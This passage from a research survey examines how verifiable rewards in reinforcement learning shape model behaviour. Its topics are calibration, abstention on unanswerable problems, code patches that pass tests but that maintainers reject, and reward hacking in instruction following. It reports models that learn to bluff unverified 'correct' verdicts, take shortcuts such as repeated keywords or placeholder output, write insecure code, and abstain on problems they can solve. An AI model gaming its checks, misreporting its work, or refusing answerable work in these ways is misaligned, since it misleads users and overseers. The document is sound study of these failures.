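The pass/fail reward improved calibration on the training task, but apparently only because the model got more answers right. Its stated confidence seems to have been close to 100% almost every time. When a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its calibration error equals its error rate, and the two matched for this model both on the training task (37%) and on the other datasets (46%).

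Accuracy on the other datasets barely changed, so nothing offset this overconfidence, and calibration ended up worse than before training. Training on the task therefore lowered a quality that the reward left out, although the reward wasn't perfectly accurate, since it required answers to match the reference word for word. Adding the Brier score removed most of the damage to calibration and lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point. It needed no data beyond the reference answers the developers already had.

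Damani and colleagues also applied the method to mathematics, where it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. First training the model to imitate worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further, but made the model much less accurate outside mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Problems that have no answer

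The rewards above train a policy to express uncertainty about its own ability to answer. But sometimes the problem is in the question, which omits information the answer depends on. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 attempts to answer such questions. Only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing, and 52% of the answers were wrong. We can't tell from those figures alone which stage of training is responsible.

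Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly studied the effect of training on a task reward. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out that the numbers start from 1. A model trained only on ordinary problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

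Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Even so, training with the task reward on ordinary problems made all four models abstain less often on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on only 30% of the unanswerable problems in a set written by people, and after training it abstained on 8%.

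This training included no unanswerable problems, so the reward never scored an answer to one. Abstaining always earned 0 on ordinary problems, and the model learned to avoid it even on problems where abstaining would have been right. A test for unstated requirements therefore needs to include situations that never came up in training.

For the repair, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and extended the reward:

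- If the problem has an answer, the correct answer earns 1, and anything else earns 0.
- If the problem has no answer, "I don't know" earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

The table compares models trained with and without the replacement. The abstention figures come from 246 altered problems that people had verified as unanswerable. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Abstention without | Abstention with 10% | GSM8K accuracy without | GSM8K accuracy with 10% |
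|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three larger models changed greatly and lost a modest amount of accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set, possibly because a policy that rarely abstains seldom receives the reward for abstaining, so training has few abstentions to reinforce.

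Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further for most models. At a share of 50%, average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model. The reward gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a share u of the problems has no answer and a policy can't tell which ones. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)·q, where q is the chance of answering an ordinary problem correctly, so abstaining is better if q is below u/(1 − u). That threshold is 11% when u is 10%, 43% when u is 30%, and 100% when u is 50%. At a share of 50%, such a policy would do best to abstain on everything. Accuracy fell by much less than that would imply, so the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of problem to a useful extent.

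The evidence for this is weaker outside mathematics. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate was 0.09 without the altered problems and 0.99 with them. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the model may have become too ready to abstain on factual questions in general.

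This repair added a second reward that a program can check and used no preference data. That reward was inexact. When Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of o3-mini's altered problems, they judged 87% to be properly unanswerable, so on some of the others it may have rewarded the model for abstaining when the model could have found an answer. The reward also gives no credit for abstaining on a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model. If a policy treats a problem as certain to have an answer, guessing still maximizes its expected reward, so developers would also need something like the error penalty.

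### Fewer abstentions through imitation

Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason that reasoning models so rarely abstain. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared related models on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and measured accuracy and calibration error on the questions that all the compared models had attempted.

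| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained by supervised distillation, which means it learned to imitate answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written. It left 97% fewer questions unanswered than the ordinary chat model. The reinforcement-trained model left only 13 fewer unanswered than the distilled model. The pattern was the same at 14 billion parameters, where the chat model left 1,136 questions unanswered, the distilled model 102 and the reinforcement-trained model 103. So reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the drop within the Qwen family.

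A pass/fail score may still have been the indirect cause. DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions when it selected R1's reasoning examples. Such a filter discards every "I don't know", just as a reward of zero discourages it. A model trained to imitate the remaining examples therefore gets almost no examples of giving up on a difficult problem.

Fewer abstentions can be good or bad. Tu and colleagues' table marks a lower count as better, and some users would rather have a guess than nothing. But the 32-billion-parameter models were right on only about 17% of the shared questions. If they did about as well on the questions they had newly started to answer, their total of right answers would rise, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the new answers would score −0.66 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

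The DeepSeek pair suggests that heavy training on task rewards doesn't have to ruin calibration. R1 left far fewer questions unanswered than V3, but its calibration error was also much lower. Higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the drop in calibration error, which was 18 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 7. R1's training also included selected examples and preference rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the task reward.

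Tu and colleagues add that side effects similar to those they describe for RLVR also appear after supervised training on long reasoning and after RLHF. So replacing the task reward with human comparisons would not necessarily make a model more candid.

### Verdicts that no test can confirm

A mathematical result can be checked against a reference answer, but for some claims only one of the two verdicts can be verified. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but no finite set of tests can prove that an ordinary program has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards the verdict that can't be verified.

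They asked models whether short Python functions were correct. Half of the functions contained a planted bug. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function failed, and a program would run the function to check this. It could also answer "correct", which the reward accepted without a check. The payments were:

- b for the verdict "correct"
- r for the verdict "buggy" with an input that really exposes a bug
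- 0 for the verdict "buggy" with an input that doesn't

On a buggy function, the false verdict "correct" always earns b. The honest verdict earns r only if the model finds a suitable input. If it does so with probability p, honesty earns more on average when p·r > b, or

p · r / b > 1

One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. For training to favour the honest attempt in this model, r has to be more than 1/0.735 ≈ 1.36 times b. If b = 1 and r = 1.2, the honest attempt earns 0.88 on average and the bluff earns 1, so training favours the bluff even though r is larger than b.

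The functions without a bug raise the bar further at first. On those functions "correct" is the right verdict, and an update that makes the model more likely to give it there also makes it more likely to give it on buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a GRPO step to increase honesty on buggy functions:

p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate, with more weight on functions for which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the relative strength of the push from functions without a bug, which shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for them. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation; dividing would move the threshold. For the coding model, the condition initially required a p·r/b of about 2.1, so r had to be nearly 2.9 times b. When r/b is between 1.36 and 2.9, they predict that honesty will fall at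 first, then recover if the model is still making enough honest attempts.

Their results for the coding model fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, it called 80% of the functions without a bug "correct".

| p·r/b | r/b | Honesty on buggy functions | Functions without a bug called "correct" at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.29 | collapsed to 3% or less | |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | fell nearly to zero, still recovering when training ended | |
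| 2 | 2.72 | survived | 79% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 93% | 45% |

The last row shows the harm from setting r too high. When r was about four times b, the model reported most of the bugs but also called more than half of the sound functions buggy. It never received a reward for this, because no input can expose a bug that isn't there. The strong push towards "buggy" on functions with bugs had also affected its answers on sound ones. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate from their measurements that this begins when p·r/b is about 2.2, or r is about three times b. A second model, Phi-3.5, behaved similarly, and the share of sound functions it called "correct" fell from 74% to 52%.

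An error penalty can do the same kind of harm. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Only the reward for abstaining doesn't depend on a check. The model's accuracy before training was 70.1%, so always abstaining would score better than answering everything once the penalty exceeded 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" to nearly everything, including problems it had been able to solve. The best policy for a penalty c is to answer when confidence is above c/(1 + c), which is 90% for a penalty of 9, but training doesn't always find that policy.

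These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps, and each code setting had only one run. Bottman and Oblomkov leave open whether the thresholds hold for larger models or open-ended tasks.

The reward b is also inexact, because it rewards a false statement when the function is buggy. By the definitions used for faulty checkers, the bluff is therefore a hack. Bottman and Oblomkov could have caught it by running hidden tests, but they left those tests out so that the planted bugs would stand in for bugs that real tests miss. Someone who defends exact rewards can fairly reply that this error shouldn't count against exact rewards, which don't make it.

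The same work contains a result in their favour. In its main experiments, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. A program can check either verdict, because a proof certifies that the statement follows, and a complete list of everything that follows certifies that it doesn't. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid certificates, with b = 0 and r = 1, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training. The models bluffed only when unproved claims were deliberately rewarded.

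After such a collapse, the models' internal activations still contained information about the right verdict. The reward had changed the models' reports more than their ability to distinguish derivable statements from underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations. In ten collapsed Datalog models, the probe scored a randomly chosen derivable statement higher than an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

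A real check also protected honesty in a way that its average reward can't explain. In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, matching the real check's average reward at the start of training. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the bluff initially earned slightly more than the honest verdict. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine with a real check ended up honest. The real check rewarded only valid certificates, so the models got better at producing them. In the five honest runs, the honest verdict came to earn more than the bluff before the model had stopped trying honest verdicts.

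Rewarding only certificates works in Datalog because both verdicts have one. If the verdict "correct" were never rewarded for ordinary Python functions, the model would get no reward for the right verdict on a sound function. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model on buggy functions alone, so nothing rewarded it for calling a sound function "correct". Its honesty about bugs rose from the start, but within 30 steps it was calling every sound function buggy. To train both verdicts, a developer needs further evidence that a function is sound, such as a formal proof, a much larger set of tests, or the judgement of someone who has read the code.

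## Code quality: patches that pass the tests and are not accepted

Open-source software projects already rely on the judgement of someone who has read the code. A contributor proposes a change, or patch, in a pull request. Tests run automatically, but a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the code or ask for changes.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. It tests coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run commands. The agent receives a description of the problem and a copy of the code, and its patch succeeds if the tests then pass, without review by a maintainer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models on attempts that pass such benchmarks.

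### How maintainers judged patches that had passed

In March 2026 the research organisation METR compared the two standards. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid fix had failed the tests.

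Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided all acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for the inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

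The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, and a defender of exact rewards could object that a reward learned from such reviews would inherit their inconsistency. But many of these rejections seem to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Even when patches that met this lower standard counted as successes, the models scored only about half as high as they did with the tests.

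The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Scores from maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). This difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, whereas human contributors usually do, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the gap look wider. Other choices favoured the models, as the maintainers ignored missing tests and the researchers removed stray debugging files before the review.

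According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel Becker thinks that even a tenfold gap would close quickly at the current rate of progress. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 97% by September 2026. That score does not measure how many of the patches maintainers would merge.

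Agents' patches that do get merged seem to hold up fairly well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the other three agents were not significantly different from the rate for people. Someone had already chosen to merge all of these patches, so the result can't show how agents' code would do without that selection.

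### Bad style and broken code

The finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing patches combines two different problems. The maintainers recorded a main reason for each rejection:

- Code quality: the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
- Breaks other code: the patch solves the problem but damages something else.
- Core functionality: the patch has bugs or doesn't solve the problem.

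A few rejections had no recorded reason. The rejections for code quality concern unstated requirements, and more accurate tests would not have prevented them. The other two reasons suggest a faulty checker, since the tests accepted a patch that didn't work properly.

Functional errors and poor code quality were both common enough to matter, and the mix varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and maintainers rejected them only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

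OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, shows how often coding tests are inexact. It examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had previously recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five software engineers on each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

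Three of the four kinds of fault in the audit mainly cause good patches to fail, so it doesn't follow that 30% of passing patches are wrong. These three are tests that require particular implementation details, prompts that leave out something the hidden tests require, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour. Only the fourth, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks, and it was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4%. In training, overly strict tests would discourage correct patches and encourage ones that happen to match a hidden detail.

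### One line or sixty

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes two patches for a short function with an off-by-one error in a boundary. The first fixes the error by changing a single line. The second, by GPT-5.4, deletes five lines and adds 60, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both patches pass all five tests, so a reward based on the tests would give them the same score, and better tests would not help.

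A maintainer would have good reason to reject the longer one, because someone has to read every added line and work out whether it changes anything the tests don't cover. A program could check some of the likely objections:

| Objection to the longer patch | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|
| It changes far more lines than necessary | Yes, given a known minimal fix to compare it with |
| It adds branches and nested conditions | Yes, but such counts match people's sense of readability only roughly |
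| It breaks the project's style rules | Yes, if someone has written the rules down |
| It handles missing values differently | Yes, once someone decides how the function should handle them |
| It adds a feature nobody asked for | Not reliably, because this depends on what the request meant |

The size of the edit is a good measure of how easy a working patch is to review. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working patches. When a majority found one patch easier to review, it was the smaller edit 95% of the time. A count of added complexity matched the majority preference 73% of the time. Size is not an exact measure, though. In a separate check of 100 unusually large patches, 79 contained unnecessary changes, but 17 were valid alternative fixes.

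Models often write smaller patches when asked. Across 50 model settings, asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess edit by about a third and raised the share of patches that passed by 2.3 points. A general request for quality may not work as well. When Kadam told four models to write high-quality code, an automatic analyser found more maintainability issues in every model's code.

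### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Researchers can test code for security separately from function. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real projects. A human programmer had once written each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The agent has to write the feature again from a request that doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that the flaw is absent.

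The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure. About four in five working solutions were therefore insecure. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, since the benchmark contains only features that a person had already got wrong. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid made its code more secure but lowered its functional correctness by about 7 points.

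Newer agents still have this problem. In Kadam's tests, current frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original study.

A developer could add security tests to the reward, but only for flaws someone has anticipated. Automatic scanners look for a wider range of flaws but make mistakes. *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a similar benchmark, labels code "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable" when only a scanner flags it.

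Insecure code can pass the tests even when security is a stated requirement. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that looked like a successful security repair. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the original call that let an attacker run commands. The patch still passed the functional checks, which were faulty if the task was to remove the flaw.

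### Training on tests alone

None of these evaluations can show that training on tests caused the poor quality, because the models had gone through several kinds of training and the human code they learned from has similar faults. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, the more capable ones also wrote more maintainable and more secure code. Training on tests could still break the usual link between working code and good code, as in causal Goodhart. To find out, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards.

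Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, did this with coding models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One version of each model received a reward only for passing tests, and another also received one when an automatic analysis found no faults. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of tasks. For the database queries, the analysis checks for SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker enter text that the database runs as a command. For the general programming problems, it checks for maintainability faults such as missing or mismatched data types.

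| Tasks | Reward | Works | No fault found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| | tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| | tests and analysis | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Mixed security tasks | before training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| | tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| | tests and analysis | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| Programming problems | before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
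| | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | tests and analysis | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The database results are the strongest evidence so far that training on a task reward can make a model worse overall. The model solved more of the tasks, but the share of programs that both worked and were safe fell from 59% to 3.5%. Security also fell sharply in the two smaller models. On the other two sets of tasks, which used the same kind of reward, the quality of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs fell only slightly, and more of them both worked and had no detected fault than before training.

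It isn't clear why the database results were so bad. The test set has 85 tasks, so 50 of the model's 55 working programs were safe before training, and only 3 of 74 were safe afterward. If safe and unsafe programs had the same chance of a reward, the softmax example would predict that safe programs would become even more common. Unsafe queries may have been easier to get right during training, but Yao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

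The perfect security score in the third row calls for some caution because the same analysis supplied both the reward and the score. This overlap doesn't affect the drop under the test-only reward, which didn't use the analysis. However, the detector is deliberately conservative and may flag some safe code.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, ran a similar experiment on debugging. They trained three models on 5,274 programs with one faulty line each, first with a reward for passing tests and then with a second term that measures how much of the edit was necessary. To compute the second term, a program puts the model's edit in place of the reference fix, runs the tests, and finds the smallest part of the edit that still repairs the bug. Precision is roughly the number of necessary lines divided by the number of edited lines. For a patch that passes, the total reward is

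2/3 + 1/3 · 2p / (1 + p), where p is the precision

A one-line fix has a precision of 1 and earns 1. If a patch changes ten lines and only one was necessary, its precision is 0.1 and it earns about 0.73. (The training algorithm then rescales the two terms separately.)

Each cell in the next table gives three values, measured before training, after training on tests alone, and after training on tests and precision. The last column comes from 1,512 bug-free programs that the models were still asked to fix.

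| Model size | Passes tests | Precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 36.5 → 55.1 → 55.3% | 35.8 → 30.0 → 64.9% | 15.3 → 13.8 → 3.0 | 30.6 → 19.3 → 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 41.2 → 63.9 → 62.5% | 43.9 → 41.7 → 67.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 → 3.0 | 36.6 → 30.7 → 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 72.9 → 76.3 → 79.3% | 49.8 → 43.2 → 79.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 → 2.6 | 31.1 → 26.9 → 45.8% |

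These figures support a weaker claim than the one Zhan and colleagues make, that the test-only reward is the root cause of unnecessary editing. All three models were already making overly large edits before this training, and on new tasks the two smaller ones made slightly shorter edits afterwards. But precision fell in all three, by 2 to 7 points.

The clearest harm was that the models became more likely to change correct programs. Every program in training had a bug, so leaving the code alone never earned a reward, just as answering "I don't know" never did in the training on ordinary mathematics problems. Even so, the share of correct programs that failed their tests after the model's attempt fell from 19.3% to 17.8% in the smallest model and from 18.7% to 11.4% in the middle one.

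Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without a reward term for edit size. With the term, a patch that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned 0.1 − e, where e is the excess edit, with a maximum close to 1. A working patch with an excess of 0.5 therefore earned −0.4, less than a patch that didn't work. The model trained with this penalty still passed 78.2% of new tasks with an average excess of 0.05, compared with 73.5% and 0.19 for the model rewarded only for correctness. This shows that the extra term helps, but not that the correctness reward had made the edits larger.

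### Rules for quality can fail too

Each of these repairs relied on a program and needed no comparisons between answers. But a rule can be a poor proxy for quality. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the absence of security flaws in an early experiment, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Zhu and colleagues added a term for code complexity to the reward, and the resulting patches added slightly more complexity than those from the correctness reward alone.

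*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar case. The developers gave the model a small bonus for answers with several separate edits and a small penalty for answers with only one. The model began to add pointless edits, such as trivial comments. The median number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41 while the acceptance rate fell, and the developers concluded that they should remove the bonus.

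Zhu and colleagues tested preference learning as another way to teach a model to make small edits. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A program built each pair from working patches, marking the smallest edit as preferred over the largest. The DPO model passed 78.7% of new tasks, about the same as the model trained with the size penalty, but its average excess edit was almost twice as large, at 0.09. Its score on a general programming benchmark also fell by 4.6 points, while the other model's rose by 0.6. For a requirement that a program can measure this well, rewarding the measurement worked better than turning it into preferences.

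## Respect for the user: instructions whose checkable part is rewarded

Users ask for many things that a program can measure, including an edit of a certain size, fewer than 200 words, three bullet points, or an answer without commas. They usually attach these constraints to a request that a program can't judge nearly as well, such as a summary of a report.

IF-Eval has 25 types of constraint, each with a short Python function that checks it and can also supply a reward. Developers take an ordinary request, add one or more constraints, and score each answer with

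reward = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with a reward of this form. A program that counts words makes almost no mistakes, but this reward doesn't depend on whether the answer deals with the request.

### An answer that passes every check

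One of their sample prompts is about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. Each price cut of 1 yuan sells 25 more pots a day. The user asks which cut maximises daily profit and adds four constraints. The daily profit after a cut of x yuan is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6.

The over-optimised model gave no price and no profit. It wrote "call implement physical shoulder interview interview" in bold, again and again.

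| Constraint | How the output meets it |
|---|---|
| Use "interview" at least 5 times | Twice in every repetition |
| Write at least 972 words | 162 repetitions of six words are enough |
| Include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder" | All four in every repetition |
| Highlight at least 6 sections | Every word is in bold |

If each constraint has a weight of 1, this output earns the maximum of 4 once it is long enough, while a correct and clear solution of 900 words earns 3.

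Every check was correct, so the reward measures the constraints exactly, but it does not cover everything the user wanted. Another exact check would have helped here, because a program can compare an answer with 10,404, though nobody has such a check for a recipe or a letter of complaint.

### How far the damage goes

Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its preference tuning and trained it on the IF-Eval constraints and 29 new ones. They then tested it on IFBench, a benchmark they built from 58 constraints that appear in neither set. AlpacaEval again measures answers to open-ended prompts.

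| Training | IF-Eval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and a preference reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The IFBench column shows that exact rewards can help models follow unfamiliar kinds of constraint. Many models of the time scored above 80 on IF-Eval, but leading ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below 50 on IFBench, which suggests that developers had tuned their models to IF-Eval's 25 constraint types. Training with checks on more varied constraints raised the score on unfamiliar ones by 19 points. Transfer was still limited, because models did worse even on a familiar type of constraint if training had used a different range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test asked for 1 to 20.

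After this training, the model scored 12 points lower on AlpacaEval but only about a point lower on school mathematics, so it hadn't simply become worse at everything. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers dealt with the request, ignoring the constraints, and it rated the answers from before this training higher. That result is harder to interpret, because obeying a strange constraint can make an answer worse even when the model addresses both the constraint and the request. For example, a one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will rarely be good.

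Lambert and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in the original Tülu 3 work. Their final 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points on IF-Eval with no loss on AlpacaEval. Some runs reached 84.8 on IF-Eval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests, and the team chose an earlier checkpoint. They also published examples of over-optimised answers to prompts with constraints. The two recipes differ in more than the amount of training, but their results are consistent with optimisation doing harm only when there is a lot of it.

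### Putting the request back into the reward

The last row of the table comes from adding a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the score from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

Training with a threshold of 7, roughly the reward model's average score, recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but erased about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The recovery is the most direct evidence so far that preference learning can repair damage from an exact reward. However, the run lasted 1,100 steps, while a typical run in the same work took 2,000, so shorter training might explain part of both changes.

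Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, tried to fix this problem without comparisons. (This is a different Guo from the first author of *DeepSeek-R1*.) In their example, a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A script looks for the brackets, so a policy can earn the reward by returning the placeholder "<<title>>".

Guo and colleagues built their training set from public collections of instructions. A language model added constraints step by step, and each constraint had either a script to check it or, for matters such as style, a checklist of yes/no questions for a judge. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then tried every instruction eight times. They kept an instruction only if one to four attempts passed, which removed trivial instructions and most of the self-contradictory ones. After further filtering, 3,625 instructions remained.

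During training, a judge model also applied a test called IntentCheck, inferring what the user wanted and checking whether the answer provided it. The reward was 1 if the answer passed the scripts, the checklists and IntentCheck, and 0 otherwise.

To find out whether this worked, they wrote separate trip wires, which are instructions that invite a shortcut. A program looked for four kinds of shortcut: copied placeholders, dummy lists, pointless repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers. The trip wires never affected the reward, so the policy had no incentive to evade them.

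Models trained with scripts alone took shortcuts on as many as 65.7% of trap instructions. Guo and colleagues credit IntentCheck with lowering the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A KL penalty did not prevent the problem. One version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IF-Eval despite a high rate of shortcuts, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a model is answering its users.

With IntentCheck, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on IF-Eval rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average over 12 general tests barely changed. Its score on WildBench, a test of practical requests, rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but some of this gain may reflect the preferences of the judge model, which also judged the training answers. At least one score fell, from 57.6% to 48.8%, for instructions about content on another benchmark.

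*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to decide whether an answer meets "soft" ones, such as a particular style. Each part gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their average.

The judge is far from exact. In a preliminary test, QwQ-32B and code each had to pick the better of two answers. When the answers differed only on soft constraints, QwQ-32B succeeded 48.1% of the time and code 13.2%. On hard constraints, code succeeded 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. Three of these rates are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as failures.

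Suppose the flower shop's owner also wants the explanation in plain language, and every judge's verdict is correct. Three possible answers would then score as follows under the four rewards.

| Answer | Checks only | Checks and preference model | VerIF | IFDecorator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words, no solution | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good solution, slightly too short | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good solution that passes every check | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

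The short solution gets a higher reward than the repeated words only because of the preference model, and the owner would surely agree with that ranking. IFDecorator's strict rule removes the reward for nonsense but doesn't teach the policy that an almost correct response is better than nonsense. This is one reason IFDecorator needs instructions that the policy can sometimes follow completely.

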